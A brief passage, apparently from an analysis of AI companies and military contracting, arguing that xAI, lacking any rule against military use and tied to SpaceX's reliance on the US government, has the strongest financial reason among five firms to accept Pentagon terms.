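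xAI never had a rule against military use, so the Starshield arrangement, in which the government decides and the company supplies, would suit it better than the restrictions on commercial Starlink. Its parent, SpaceX, also depends on the US government far more than Anthropic does, which gives xAI the strongest financial reason of the five to accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposes.
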